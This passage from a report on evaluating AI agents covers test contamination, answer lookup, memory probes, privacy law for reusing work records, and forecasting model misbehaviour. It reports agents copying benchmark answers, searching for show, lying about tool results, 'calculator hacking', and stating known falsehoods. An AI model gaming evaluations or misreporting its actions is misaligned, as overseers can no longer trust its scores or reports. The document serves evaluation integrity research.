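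Even with a split by date, developers can fit an agent to the test cases by adjusting its instructions until it passes them. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, warns that researchers sometimes make the same mistake when they set alarm thresholds using the test data. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) includes an agent that a program had improved using feedback from the same tasks on which it was finally tested. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent's score rose from 71.5% to 74.9%, but the study warns against treating this as a fair comparison with other agents.

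### Answers that agents look up

Much of the evidence on agents looking up answers comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from records of past work. Each task gives an agent the code of a public software project from just before its developers fixed a bug, and the real fix is still on the internet. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that engineers reviewed for fairness.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* reports that the test environments for a multilingual version also contained each project's later history, including the fix. Agents could use an identifier in the task description to find the fix. The paper compares eight models on 300 tasks with and without that history. When it was removed, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0, and none of the eight improved. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller drops may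 be due to chance.

If a customer's complaint quotes a ticket number, an agent that can search today's ticket system may find the resolution under that number.

Looked-up answers were much rarer in older tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and searched it for text in the format of the answer. GPT-5 succeeded this way more often than the older o3, so the problem may grow as agents become more capable. CAISI also points out that an agent can look up an answer even if the case is newer than the model.

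Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web to answer medical exam questions. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time when it found a page containing the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. Part of this rise came from cases where the agent had not answered yet, which were common and counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that looked-up answers and similar leaks raised scores on a whole benchmark by up to 4%.

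A leak does not always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, but scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. A suspicious web address in the search results is even weaker evidence that a leak raised the score. On two of six benchmarks, Tongyi did worse on questions where one appeared.

Restricting an agent to trusted sources helps only if the answers are not in them. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to those 100 exam questions. But it found 78% of the answers on a benchmark built from PubMed articles. Similarly, if a company builds test cases from its tickets and lets the agent search those tickets, the agent could find the answers there.

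### Why a date filter is not enough

A search engine's date filter can let later information through, even when it is set to leave out newer pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and DuckDuckGo's on 389. Leaks were common and substantially raised the measured accuracy of the forecasts. One reason for the leaks is that people update old pages, which may keep their original dates.

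The results a search returns can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. It returned an article about how the US Electoral College works, which is relevant to that date only because of the attack on the Capitol in 2021. In a company's knowledge base, an article about approved carriers could be dated last year but include an edit made yesterday. The evaluator needs a copy of the knowledge base saved before the decision point, rather than today's version filtered by date.

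Blocking access is safer, but it can remove things the agent should have. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the researchers banned web retrieval and commands that display a project's history, accepting that some tasks included links the agent might need. Where they could not disable the commands, they counted any successful run that used one as a failure. This prevents copying, but it also penalises an agent that only looked at old changes, as a human engineer would. Removing only the later history, as in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, is better for testing incident work.

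### Has the model seen the case in training?

Evaluators can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to look for indirect signs. Each of these checks can mislead.

| Check | With the lorry | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases from after the model's training data ends | Test only on more recent breakdowns | The end date may be approximate, and an older record may describe the same recurring fault |
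| Remove the key evidence | Withhold the carrier directory and see whether the agent still names Halden | The remaining text may reveal the answer |
| Change names and numbers | Rename the carriers, or put Norvik seven hours away instead of three | The new version may be harder, and a model may remember the solution without the names |
| Probe the model's memory | Give the model half of the dispatcher's note and ask for the rest | Predictable text is easy to complete, and a model may be unable to recite a case that still helps it |

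A simple comparison of older and newer cases can mislead, because the newer ones may also be harder. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published scientific findings, therefore compares tasks of similar difficulty from before and after each model's cut-off date. The agents did not do consistently better on the older tasks. The groups were small, so this is evidence against a strong effect but does not rule out a weaker one.

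Changing a number is most useful when it changes the right answer. If Norvik is seven hours away, its lorry arrives too late to save the food. An agent that still books Norvik may be repeating an old solution, or it may have got the arithmetic wrong. One failure is weak evidence, so the evaluator should check for this pattern in a sample of cases.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses a simple memory probe. It cuts off a problem after, for example, the first 60% of its text, then checks whether the model can supply the missing words or the correct answer. If a model given part of a worker's record names a carrier mentioned only in the missing part, it has probably seen the record before.

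OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more persistent probe. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it had memorized, and could change its approach after each reply. All three models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded) reproduced the real fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini recited one fix from only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the fixes and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest examples for leaks.

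OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because remembering the answer helps a model most when the grading is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, a solution could pass only if it used the name "edit_only", which the task description did not require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this name and the software version that had introduced it.

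Remembering the answer would help the agent in the same way in the lorry case if "book Halden" were the only accepted answer. It helps less when solutions are graded by what any good solution must achieve.

### How much does memory raise the score?

Evidence that a model remembers a case doesn't show that it succeeded because of that memory. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect by separating tasks the model had probably seen from the rest. They first checked whether the model could reproduce unusual snippets from a software project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's cut-off date. If both were true, they counted the task as seen.

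In tests on three open models with known training data, the method usually distinguished fixes that were in that data from fixes that weren't. Methods based on the probability a model assigns to a text did little better than chance.

Wu and colleagues then applied it to 159 leaderboard entries. The table shows results for the top entry on SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025, grouped by how long a person would need to make the fix.

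| Time to fix | Solved, probably seen | Solved, probably unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 121 of 137 (88%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 132 of 170 (78%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 10 of 17 (59%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 264 of 326 (81%) | 130 of 174 (75%) |

Leaving out the seen tasks lowers this entry's score from 78.8% to 74.7%. About 2.5 of those 4.1 points are due to the unseen tasks including more long ones, which are harder whether or not a model has seen them. The gap is larger on tasks of one to four hours, but there are only 42 of them. All of the top ten entries have a similar gap on those tasks, but their results are not independent because most use related models and all were tested on the same tasks.

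For the best entry with each model, the drop in the overall score shrank from 42.5% of the original score in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. Another possible explanation is that newer models solve so many tasks that memory can add little. The effect seems largest on hard cases, which matter most for exception records.

Another check is to compare an agent's successful solutions with the originals. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the solutions of two 2026 models had little in common with the developers' versions (similarity scores of 0.08 to 0.16), which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. A model could still reproduce a memorized idea in different code. Further training can also hide a model's earlier exposure to a solution. Experiments with small models in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*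 (2026) suggest that training on enough fresh data dilutes the effect of earlier contamination.

### Reading the agent's logs

An agent's log contains its instructions, its actions, the replies it received and often its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agent evaluations are not credible unless someone analyses these logs, because a passing score is the same whether the agent worked out the answer or copied it. In one of their examples, agents meant to research a question online found the benchmark, noted in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers.

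They recommend first deciding what the analysis should establish, then making sure the logs are complete. The evaluator writes a precise rule for recognising the behaviour and compares its results with human judgements on logs not used to write the rule. Finally, the evaluator checks how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents look for the answer only in runs they fail, this behaviour does not inflate the score.

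In the lorry case, the evaluator could check when Halden's name first appears. An agent that phones Halden before opening the directory or any old ticket must know the name from somewhere else. The evaluator should also search the replies for text from the dispatcher's note, in case the agent found it in a forgotten folder. CAISI found one of its own answers in a configuration file that agents could open.

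Reading thousands of logs by hand would take too long, so evaluators use language models for much of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasonable because spotting one kind of behaviour in a log is easier than doing the agent's job. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues' automatic detector found 83.3% of the looked-up answers and raised no false alarms. It missed the other sixth, which is a reason to treat such counts as minimums, as CAISI does.

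Log analysis is much less effective at detecting contamination from training, because the agent doesn't have to look anything up. It may mention what it remembers, as GPT-5.2 did with "edit_only", but it may also run a quick search for show and then phone Halden. Evaluators therefore need both the logs and the checks on the model's memory.

### Public or private records?

Anyone can inspect a test built from public records, which is how two separate teams found that about half of the airline tasks in τ-bench were faulty. But models may have trained on those records, and more people copy and discuss a benchmark's answers as it becomes more popular.

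OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and including canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that let developers find the test and exclude it from training. These measures protect the test files but not the original records. For example, a cloud company's review of an outage and the news reports about it have no canary strings.

An agent is less likely to have already seen private records, but outsiders have to trust the evaluator's account of the cases, answers and grading. This is a particular concern when the evaluator sells the agent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to anonymised logs. Independent evaluators could get similar access to the test cases, within the legal limits on sharing records.

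Testing can also expose private cases. If the agent runs on an outside provider's model, every case goes to that provider, whose terms of service may allow it to train on the text. Withholding the reference answer from the agent gives limited protection, because a successful agent writes an acceptable answer itself. If another model from the same provider grades the answers, the evaluator may send it the reference answer too. The evaluator should agree on terms that forbid reuse, or run the model on its own computers if the developer has released it for download.

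As a compromise, the evaluator can publish some cases and keep the others private. If the two groups are similar in age, difficulty and type, a much higher score on the public cases suggests contamination. To keep the groups similar, the evaluator should assign incidents to them at random, with all records of the same incident in one group. The evaluator should not split the incidents by date, because the aim here is to compare the groups, not to predict later work. Once a provider may have trained on a private case, the evaluator should move it to the public group, where others can at least check it.

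## Whose information is in the records, and may it be used?

Moving a private case to the public group also exposes the people in it. Anyone at the lorry company who read the breakdown case would know which dispatcher booked an unapproved carrier and which manager allowed it, and neither man agreed to have his actions used in a test.

Customers and callers may have more to lose. The ambulance dispatcher wrote down that a caller's mother had fallen and hurt her hip, and which gate leads to her house. Exception records tend to be more personal than routine ones because people have to explain why they need an exception. A customer who missed a refund deadline may tell the clerk that she was in hospital.

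Records also name people who never dealt with the organisation. The shop's ticket about the late parcel shows that the neighbour who took it in was away from home for weeks. He bought nothing from the shop and probably doesn't know the ticket exists, so he cannot object to anyone using it.

The organisation has its own reasons for keeping records private. Order processors at Strong and Miller's firm worked from an unwritten list of priority customers. A rival would like to read that list, and the other customers would resent it. An attacker could learn from Priya's incident log which payment provider the shop uses and how long its engineers take to find a fault. A lawyer for someone with food poisoning might use a file of nights when chilled food got warm. An organisation can accept these risks for itself, but it can't waive the rights of the customer or the neighbour.

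### When European law allows a second use

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted by the European Union in 2016, covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Deleting Omar's name is therefore not enough if the case still mentions the duty manager on a particular night, since his colleagues know who that was.

A company needs a legal ground for using such data. The most likely ground for building tests is the company's "legitimate interests", which it can rely on only if the interests and rights of the people in the records do not override them. Consent works badly here. Under the GDPR, people must give it freely, and a clerk may not feel free to refuse her employer. People can also withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, but the company would have to stop using the case and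 could not recall copies of the benchmark that others had already downloaded.

The company must also respect purpose limitation, the rule that it may not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The clerk wrote her ticket to settle a refund, not to test an agent. Unless the person consents or a specific law allows the new use, the GDPR lists five things that the company must consider, among others:

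| Consideration | The late-parcel ticket |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Fairly close if the shop is testing an agent for its own refunds, weak if it sells the ticket to an AI developer |
| Context in which it collected the data | The customer wrote to get her money back and would hardly expect outsiders to read her message |
| Nature of the data | Mostly harmless, but sensitive if she had mentioned an illness |
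| Possible consequences | Small for the customer, but the clerk could get into trouble for her decision |
| Safeguards | Better if the shop replaces the names and limits who can read the case |

There is no formula for combining these considerations. Privately testing the shop's own agent on a ticket with the names replaced seems fairly easy to defend, but publishing the original ticket does not.

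The GDPR gives scientific researchers more freedom to reuse personal data. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, provided the researchers protect the people concerned. If data that no longer identify anyone would be enough for the research, the researchers must use such data. A university that builds a public benchmark can probably rely on this provision, but a company choosing between two products is less clearly doing research.

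Another rule, data minimisation, conflicts with good test design. A company may process only the personal data it needs, but Datadog found that its tests were too easy when snapshots contained only the relevant data. A designer can argue that the test needs irrelevant data too. That argument holds for unrelated sensor readings and old price lists, but it is harder to make for other customers' complaints, so the designer should probably invent those. The company also needs a reason to keep data in snapshots that it would otherwise have deleted.

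The GDPR is much stricter about data on health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, trade union membership and a few other subjects. It forbids using such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or clearly made the information public, or when the data is used for research under a law with suitable safeguards. A company's legitimate interests are not an exception. The designer of a refund case can often replace "I was in hospital" with "my flight home was cancelled", but should then ask a supervisor whether the new excuse deserves the same answer.

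If the agent runs on a model hosted outside the EU, the test may send personal data there. The company then needs further safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission. A company that breaks the basic data protection rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the digital omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part about AI is now law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation gives companies more room to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. A shop might rely on this to check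 whether an agent refuses exceptions more often to disabled customers, but the regulation does not give general permission to build tests from medical details.

The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states' governments rejected this, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October. That position keeps the definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers and storing the key separately. A Council of the EU working paper describes a draft article on how to decide whether a person is identifiable. The article also calls for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board.

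Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), writes that the governments would also let companies train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interests, though people would have a right to object. The privacy group noyb fiercely criticizes the text in *AI* (2026), arguing that it covers any use of data "in the context of AI" and that companies' interests would almost always win. If noyb reads it correctly, that wording would probably cover testing as well as training.

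None of this applies yet, so a designer still has to follow the GDPR as it stands. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before negotiations with the governments can start. Rudl expected that in February 2027, but in early December the Swedish employers' organisation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest political group had halted Parliament's talks.

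### Emergency medical records in the United States

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them. Whether it covers a recorded emergency call depends on who holds the recording. An ambulance service that bills insurers electronically normally has to comply. A city's call centre may not have to, though state law may protect the call.

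HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record. One is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and every part of a date except the year. The other is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A designer who uses the first method can still write that the ambulance got stuck six minutes after the call began, but can't say which day it happened.

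### When a test of the agent becomes a test of the worker

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent beats the dispatcher has to grade the dispatcher too. In the lorry case, a dispatcher who had not phoned Omar would fail. That result helps the evaluator interpret the agent's score, but a manager could also bring it up at the dispatcher's next pay review.

A program that grades workers may be profiling them under the GDPR, whose definition of profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. The GDPR also lets member states and collective agreements set more specific rules for employees' data, with safeguards that cover workplace monitoring. These rules vary by country. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

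A company and its employees could agree that nobody will use test results in decisions about pay or discipline, that managers will see scores only for the agent, and that workers may read their cases before anyone else. The workers' review would also help the designer, because a worker may remember an approval missing from the record.

Workers can also use the GDPR to find out what an employer does with their data. Uber drivers have done so to defend their rights, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. The same page describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposed changes would weaken employees' data rights.

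### Would people report less?

Safety reports have their own protection because many of them are voluntary. Under the principles of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes the identities of companies as well as people, and the FAA does not use the reports, or anything it learns from them, to discipline anyone (NASA, 2021). But NASA says the waiver of penalties for people who report does not cover anyone found guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

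*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in aviation, on the reasoning that serious risks come to light only if front-line staff report them. Organisations that receive these reports must keep the details suitably confidential, and the United Kingdom has retained this duty in its amended version of the regulation. An airline therefore can't treat its safety reports as ordinary test material.

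People may report less if their reports are used to judge them. The best evidence is the reluctance to report that held back the systems before ASRS. But people then feared punishment, and testing an AI agent doesn't lead to anyone being punished unless the employer misuses the results. Clerks might also put less detail in their work tickets. A clerk has to write something to close a ticket, but she can write "Approved" instead of "Neighbour had parcel, asked Dana". That record would be useless for a test and not much help to the next clerk.

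One reply is that people in aviation already learn from each other's reports. According to the FAA, NASA publishes findings from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the whole aviation community, and the reports provide a basis for research on how people perform in their working conditions. Pilots have kept reporting in large numbers even though their reports are used this way. The comparison supports reusing workers' records under the same conditions, in which someone outside the employer removes identifying details and nobody can use a report against its author. It does not support letting managers search the original tickets for mistakes, even if the company calls the project an evaluation.

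### Taking the people out of a ticket

ASRS sets a high standard for de-identification. An earlier version of the FAA's rules called for deleting everything that might help identify the reporter or anyone named in the report. That standard is hard to meet when building tests from exceptions, because the unusual details that make a case worth testing also make the people in it easy to recognise.

Suppose the clerk had written a fuller ticket about the late parcel:

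> Ticket 90417. Delivered 4 May, signed for by R. Haas, no. 14 (neighbour). Ms Lind got parcel 2 June, after Haas's holiday. Wants refund 9 June. Asked Dana, ok to refund.

A program that simply blacks out names, addresses, dates and personal circumstances might leave this:

> Ticket [number]. Delivered [date], signed for by [name], [address]. [Name] got parcel [date]. Wants refund [date]. Asked [name], ok to refund.

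The record no longer shows why this case was an exception. The person who signed for the parcel now looks like the customer, nothing shows that the customer waited four weeks for it, and the request might be within the 30 days. An agent that refuses the refund would fail for missing a fact that the designer removed, and one that grants it could pass without detecting anything unusual. The supervisor is now identified only by name, so a grader can't tell whether the clerk asked the right person.

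A better method keeps the relationships between the facts. The first step is to find the identifiers, including indirect ones such as the ticket number, which leads back to the original in the shop's system. A program can find most names but may miss nicknames, misspellings and phrases like "the chemist's widow", so Xie and colleagues used both a model and manual checks when they anonymised ARFBench.

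A small error rate can still expose many people. If 500 tickets contain six names each and a program finds 99% of the 3,000 names, about 30 remain. If the misses are random, roughly one ticket in 17 still names someone. To estimate a program's miss rate, a person has to mark every name in a random sample of tickets and count the ones the program missed. Even if the program finds all 300 names in a sample, the rule of three implies that its miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, as in this example.

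The designer then replaces each identifier consistently. Haas becomes Okoro in the ticket, the courier's log and the customer's message, and his new address is still next door to the customer's. Dana gets a new name but remains a supervisor. She should probably get a different name in the next case, or a reader could collect all her decisions and work out who she is. A new clerk would learn from old tickets which supervisor tends to approve late refunds, but an agent can't if the names change between cases.

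Dates need the same care. Moving every date in the case forward by 14 days gives:

> Ticket 1. Delivered 18 May, signed for by P. Okoro, no. 8 (neighbour). Ms Berg got parcel 16 June, after Okoro's holiday. Wants refund 23 June. Asked Sam (supervisor), ok to refund.

After the shift, the customer still asks on day 36, a week after the parcel arrived. Shifting by whole weeks keeps the weekdays, which matters if an office closes on Sundays. It doesn't keep public holidays, so a case about a depot that closed early for a holiday would no longer make sense. If the designer shifts each case by a different amount, the cases may end up in the wrong order, so an evaluator who wants to train on older records and test on newer ones has to divide them before shifting the dates.

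The last step is to make rare details less specific. For example, a delivery to the only hospital on an island can become a delivery to a hospital, unless the case depends on there being no other road or ferry. If a detail is essential to the test and identifies someone, it is better to keep the case private or drop it.

To check the result, the designer can ask someone from another department, and a language model with web search, to identify the people in the case. If either succeeds, the case needs more work. Even if both fail, a colleague who was there that night could still recognize them. The shop also keeps the original ticket, so the rewritten one may still be personal data for the shop.

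### Access for outside evaluators

Governments, researchers and customers may want to check an agent without relying on its maker, but privacy makes this difficult. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that developers can look at real conversations to see how their models behave but usually can't share private ones with outsiders. The most informative evidence about a model is therefore often available only to the company that built it. A shop has much the same problem with a file of escalated complaints, which it can read but usually can't share.

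One solution is to write a new case with the same structure. The neighbour's parcel could become a parcel that a receptionist locked in a cupboard before going on sick leave. The customer still receives it late through no fault of her own, but nobody from the original ticket appears. Somebody who knows the work has to check the answer again, as with any variant of a recorded case. If a language model writes the new case, it may turn a confused, angry message into a clear and polite one, and it may copy a detail that identifies someone. The original also has to be sent to whoever runs the model.

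Alternatively, the company can run the test itself and release only the scores. Sheahan and Carroll did this with OpenAI's own conversations, reporting overall rates and statistical comparisons while keeping the conversations private. This protects people well, but outsiders cannot look for faulty cases the way τ-bench's auditors did.

Secure access lets outsiders check more. The company lets a few evaluators read the cases and the agent's logs on its own computers, and someone inspects whatever they take away. The company and the evaluators should agree beforehand that the company can remove personal details from the findings but can't veto an embarrassing score. This arrangement costs more than sending a file, and the company may still favour evaluators it expects to be friendly.

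Legal obligations could also depend on who can identify the people in the records. In a review of the Commission's proposal, the law firm Legance (2026) discusses a case in which an EU body, the SRB, sent coded data to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no reasonable means of reversing the code. Under this approach, the same data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. Tickets with replaced names might therefore not be personal data for an evaluator who receives nothing else. But an evaluator who also gets the shop's delivery logs may be able to identify the customer, and the shop has to follow the GDPR in either case.

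The remaining option is to use data that people agreed to make public. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models, and users explicitly agreed to the release of their conversations without identifying details. This avoids most consent problems, but users who know that strangers will read their messages may leave out sensitive matters. The conversations are also short. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few involve agents that use tools over many steps, the setting in which forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate.

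Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of longer, tool-using sessions from people who have consented, which AI companies would check against their private data. Records of workplace exceptions would be harder to collect because everyone involved in a ticket would have to consent, and that can include a customer, a clerk, a supervisor and a neighbour. Customers who got their refund would probably consent more often than those who did not, so the public set would contain too many generous decisions.

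A company can apply the same kind of check to rewritten cases. It runs several agents on both the original tickets, which stay private, and the rewritten ones, then publishes the rewritten cases with both sets of scores. If the agents rank differently on the two versions, or all score higher on the rewritten cases, the rewriting has changed what the test measures.

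## Do past exceptions predict future ones?

A company that tests an agent on last year's exceptions wants to know how the agent will handle next year's. That depends on whether the same kinds of exception recur, whether they recur about as often, and whether an agent that does well on the old cases also does well on the new ones. A company can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Refrigerated lorries will probably keep breaking down, but they may do so twice as often in a hot summer. And an agent that found a replacement for every lorry in the tests may get stuck if carriers stop taking bookings by phone.

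The studies below cover several kinds of work, but none gives an agent a test built from workers' exception records and then measures its later performance in the same job.

### Do the same incidents come back?

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, examined a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Engineers had sorted the 653 incidents into categories by cause. The category was new for 163 incidents (25%), so the other 75% had a kind of cause that had occurred there before.

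Of the repeats, 93.8% occurred within 20 days. One category, in which a customer's invalid setting left messages stuck in a queue, occurred 11 times in 15 days. Another, in which a network problem cut off the service that checks users' identities, recurred 22 times in a week.

These figures are less encouraging for a test designer than they look. Twenty-two incidents in a week may well come from one unrepaired fault, which a designer should count once. Recurrence within three weeks is also more useful to an agent that reads last week's tickets than to a designer who needs months to build a test set. The study does not report how many of January's categories were still occurring in December, which is what the designer would most like to know.

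However, 25% may overstate how often an established service encounters a new category of exception. If Chen and colleagues started with an empty list, they counted every category as new the first time it appeared that year, even if the service had been handling it for a decade.

Their own diagnostic system relies heavily on recent incidents. It looks for similar past incidents and multiplies each one's similarity by

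e^(−0.3 × time between the two incidents).

If the time is in days, as it seems to be, an incident from a week ago counts 12% as much as an equally similar one from today, and one from a month ago hardly counts. Chen and colleagues chose the 0.3 by experiment. Using language models that are now long out of date, the system scored 0.766 out of 1 for predicting the cause when every incident counted equally, and 0.533 when every category counted equally. The second score is lower because the system did worse on rare categories.

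How often exceptions recur also depends on how similar two must be to count as the same. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) rates how relevant the closest past incident is to each new one. The rating was above 0.8 for 18.8% of incidents and below 0.2 for 10.7%, which the paper calls entirely unique. The remaining 70% or so had something in common with an earlier incident, but that may not be enough to show how to fix the new one. For example, a connection between two services can time out because the network is broken or because one of the services has frozen, and these causes need different repairs.

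*Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) has a stricter definition, under which an incident is a repeat only if its symptom, cause and remedy all resemble those of an earlier one. In a collection of more than 2,000 investigations, repeats were about as severe as other incidents, so a test set of recurring incidents need not consist of trivial ones.

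A test for an agent should probably define exceptions by the decision the worker has to make rather than by their cause. A failed alternator and a failed gearbox are different faults to a mechanic, but they are the same exception to a dispatcher if both leave a chilled load getting warm. Two identical alternator failures are different exceptions if one lorry carries chilled meals and the other carries bottled water.

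### Guessing the next work order

Machines wear out in fairly regular ways, so maintenance might be easier to predict than software failures. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) tried to predict the next work order for two chillers, which cool water for air conditioning. For each order, they took the previous two years of records and counted how often one type of order had followed another. For example, if an oil analysis had followed six of the last ten leak checks, the model would predict a 60% chance that an oil analysis would follow the next leak check.

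| | Chiller 9 | Chiller 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first guess was right | 29.4% | 65.4% |
| True next order was not on the model's list | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Share of the most common type of order | 30.4% (refrigerant management) | 68.3% (routine maintenance) |

For chiller 9, about one order in seven was of a type that the model had not listed. The last row adds a comparison that Zhou and Patel do not make. Always guessing the most common type would have been right about as often as the model, provided the shares were similar in the test period. Knowing the previous order therefore seems to have added little. Zhou and Patel also looked for types of work that recurred at regular intervals and found no obvious pattern for either machine.

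These orders include scheduled routine work, and exceptions are presumably harder to predict. But a test designer only needs to know which kinds of exceptions will turn up over the next few months and in roughly what proportions, which is easier than predicting the next one.

Those proportions can change with the season. In 2017, chiller 9's preventive work was spread fairly evenly over the year, while its repairs clustered in summer. A test set built from that winter's orders would have had too few repairs.

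### Forecasts from replayed conversations

The most thorough attempt to forecast rates from past situations comes from OpenAI, though it uses people's chats with an AI rather than records of exceptions that workers handled. In the same study as the experiment with simulated tools, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They cut off each conversation with the previous model before a reply and had the new model write that reply. A grader based on GPT-5 then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool had returned. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the new model's release, Williams and colleagues ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

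The study is relevant because it put a new model in situations that real people had brought to an old one, then checked how accurate the forecast was, although the chats don't show what a competent person would have done and the study measured misbehaviour rather than skill.

OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts, comparable to a test set made from collected failures, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with replayed conversations on 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The measured rate on those prompts was 0.0% for every model, so they gave no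 direction.

Nine of the 13 changes came from earlier releases, which Williams and colleagues analysed retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the results, though they had improved the method after the model's release. They also corrected two errors after seeing the results, and both corrections made their method look worse.

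Replaying conversations had no overall advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. It gave the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates had hardly moved, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. Eleven rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5, and replaying was closer for eight of them. The table shows the rates for five of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

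| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It was forecast to nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. A developer who relied on the forecast would have stopped worrying about a problem that was getting worse.

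Most errors were much smaller. Over three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 17.5 or 5.7.

### Was it the old cases or the replay?

This kind of forecast can fail because people bring different problems to the new model, or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. These inputs came from the same period and the same model, so changed inputs could not explain any remaining difference from its real behaviour.

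Williams and colleagues do not give a percentage for each source of error, and errors from the two sources can partly cancel out. But the largest forecast errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect a technical cause, because they generated the replies with different software than the live service used.

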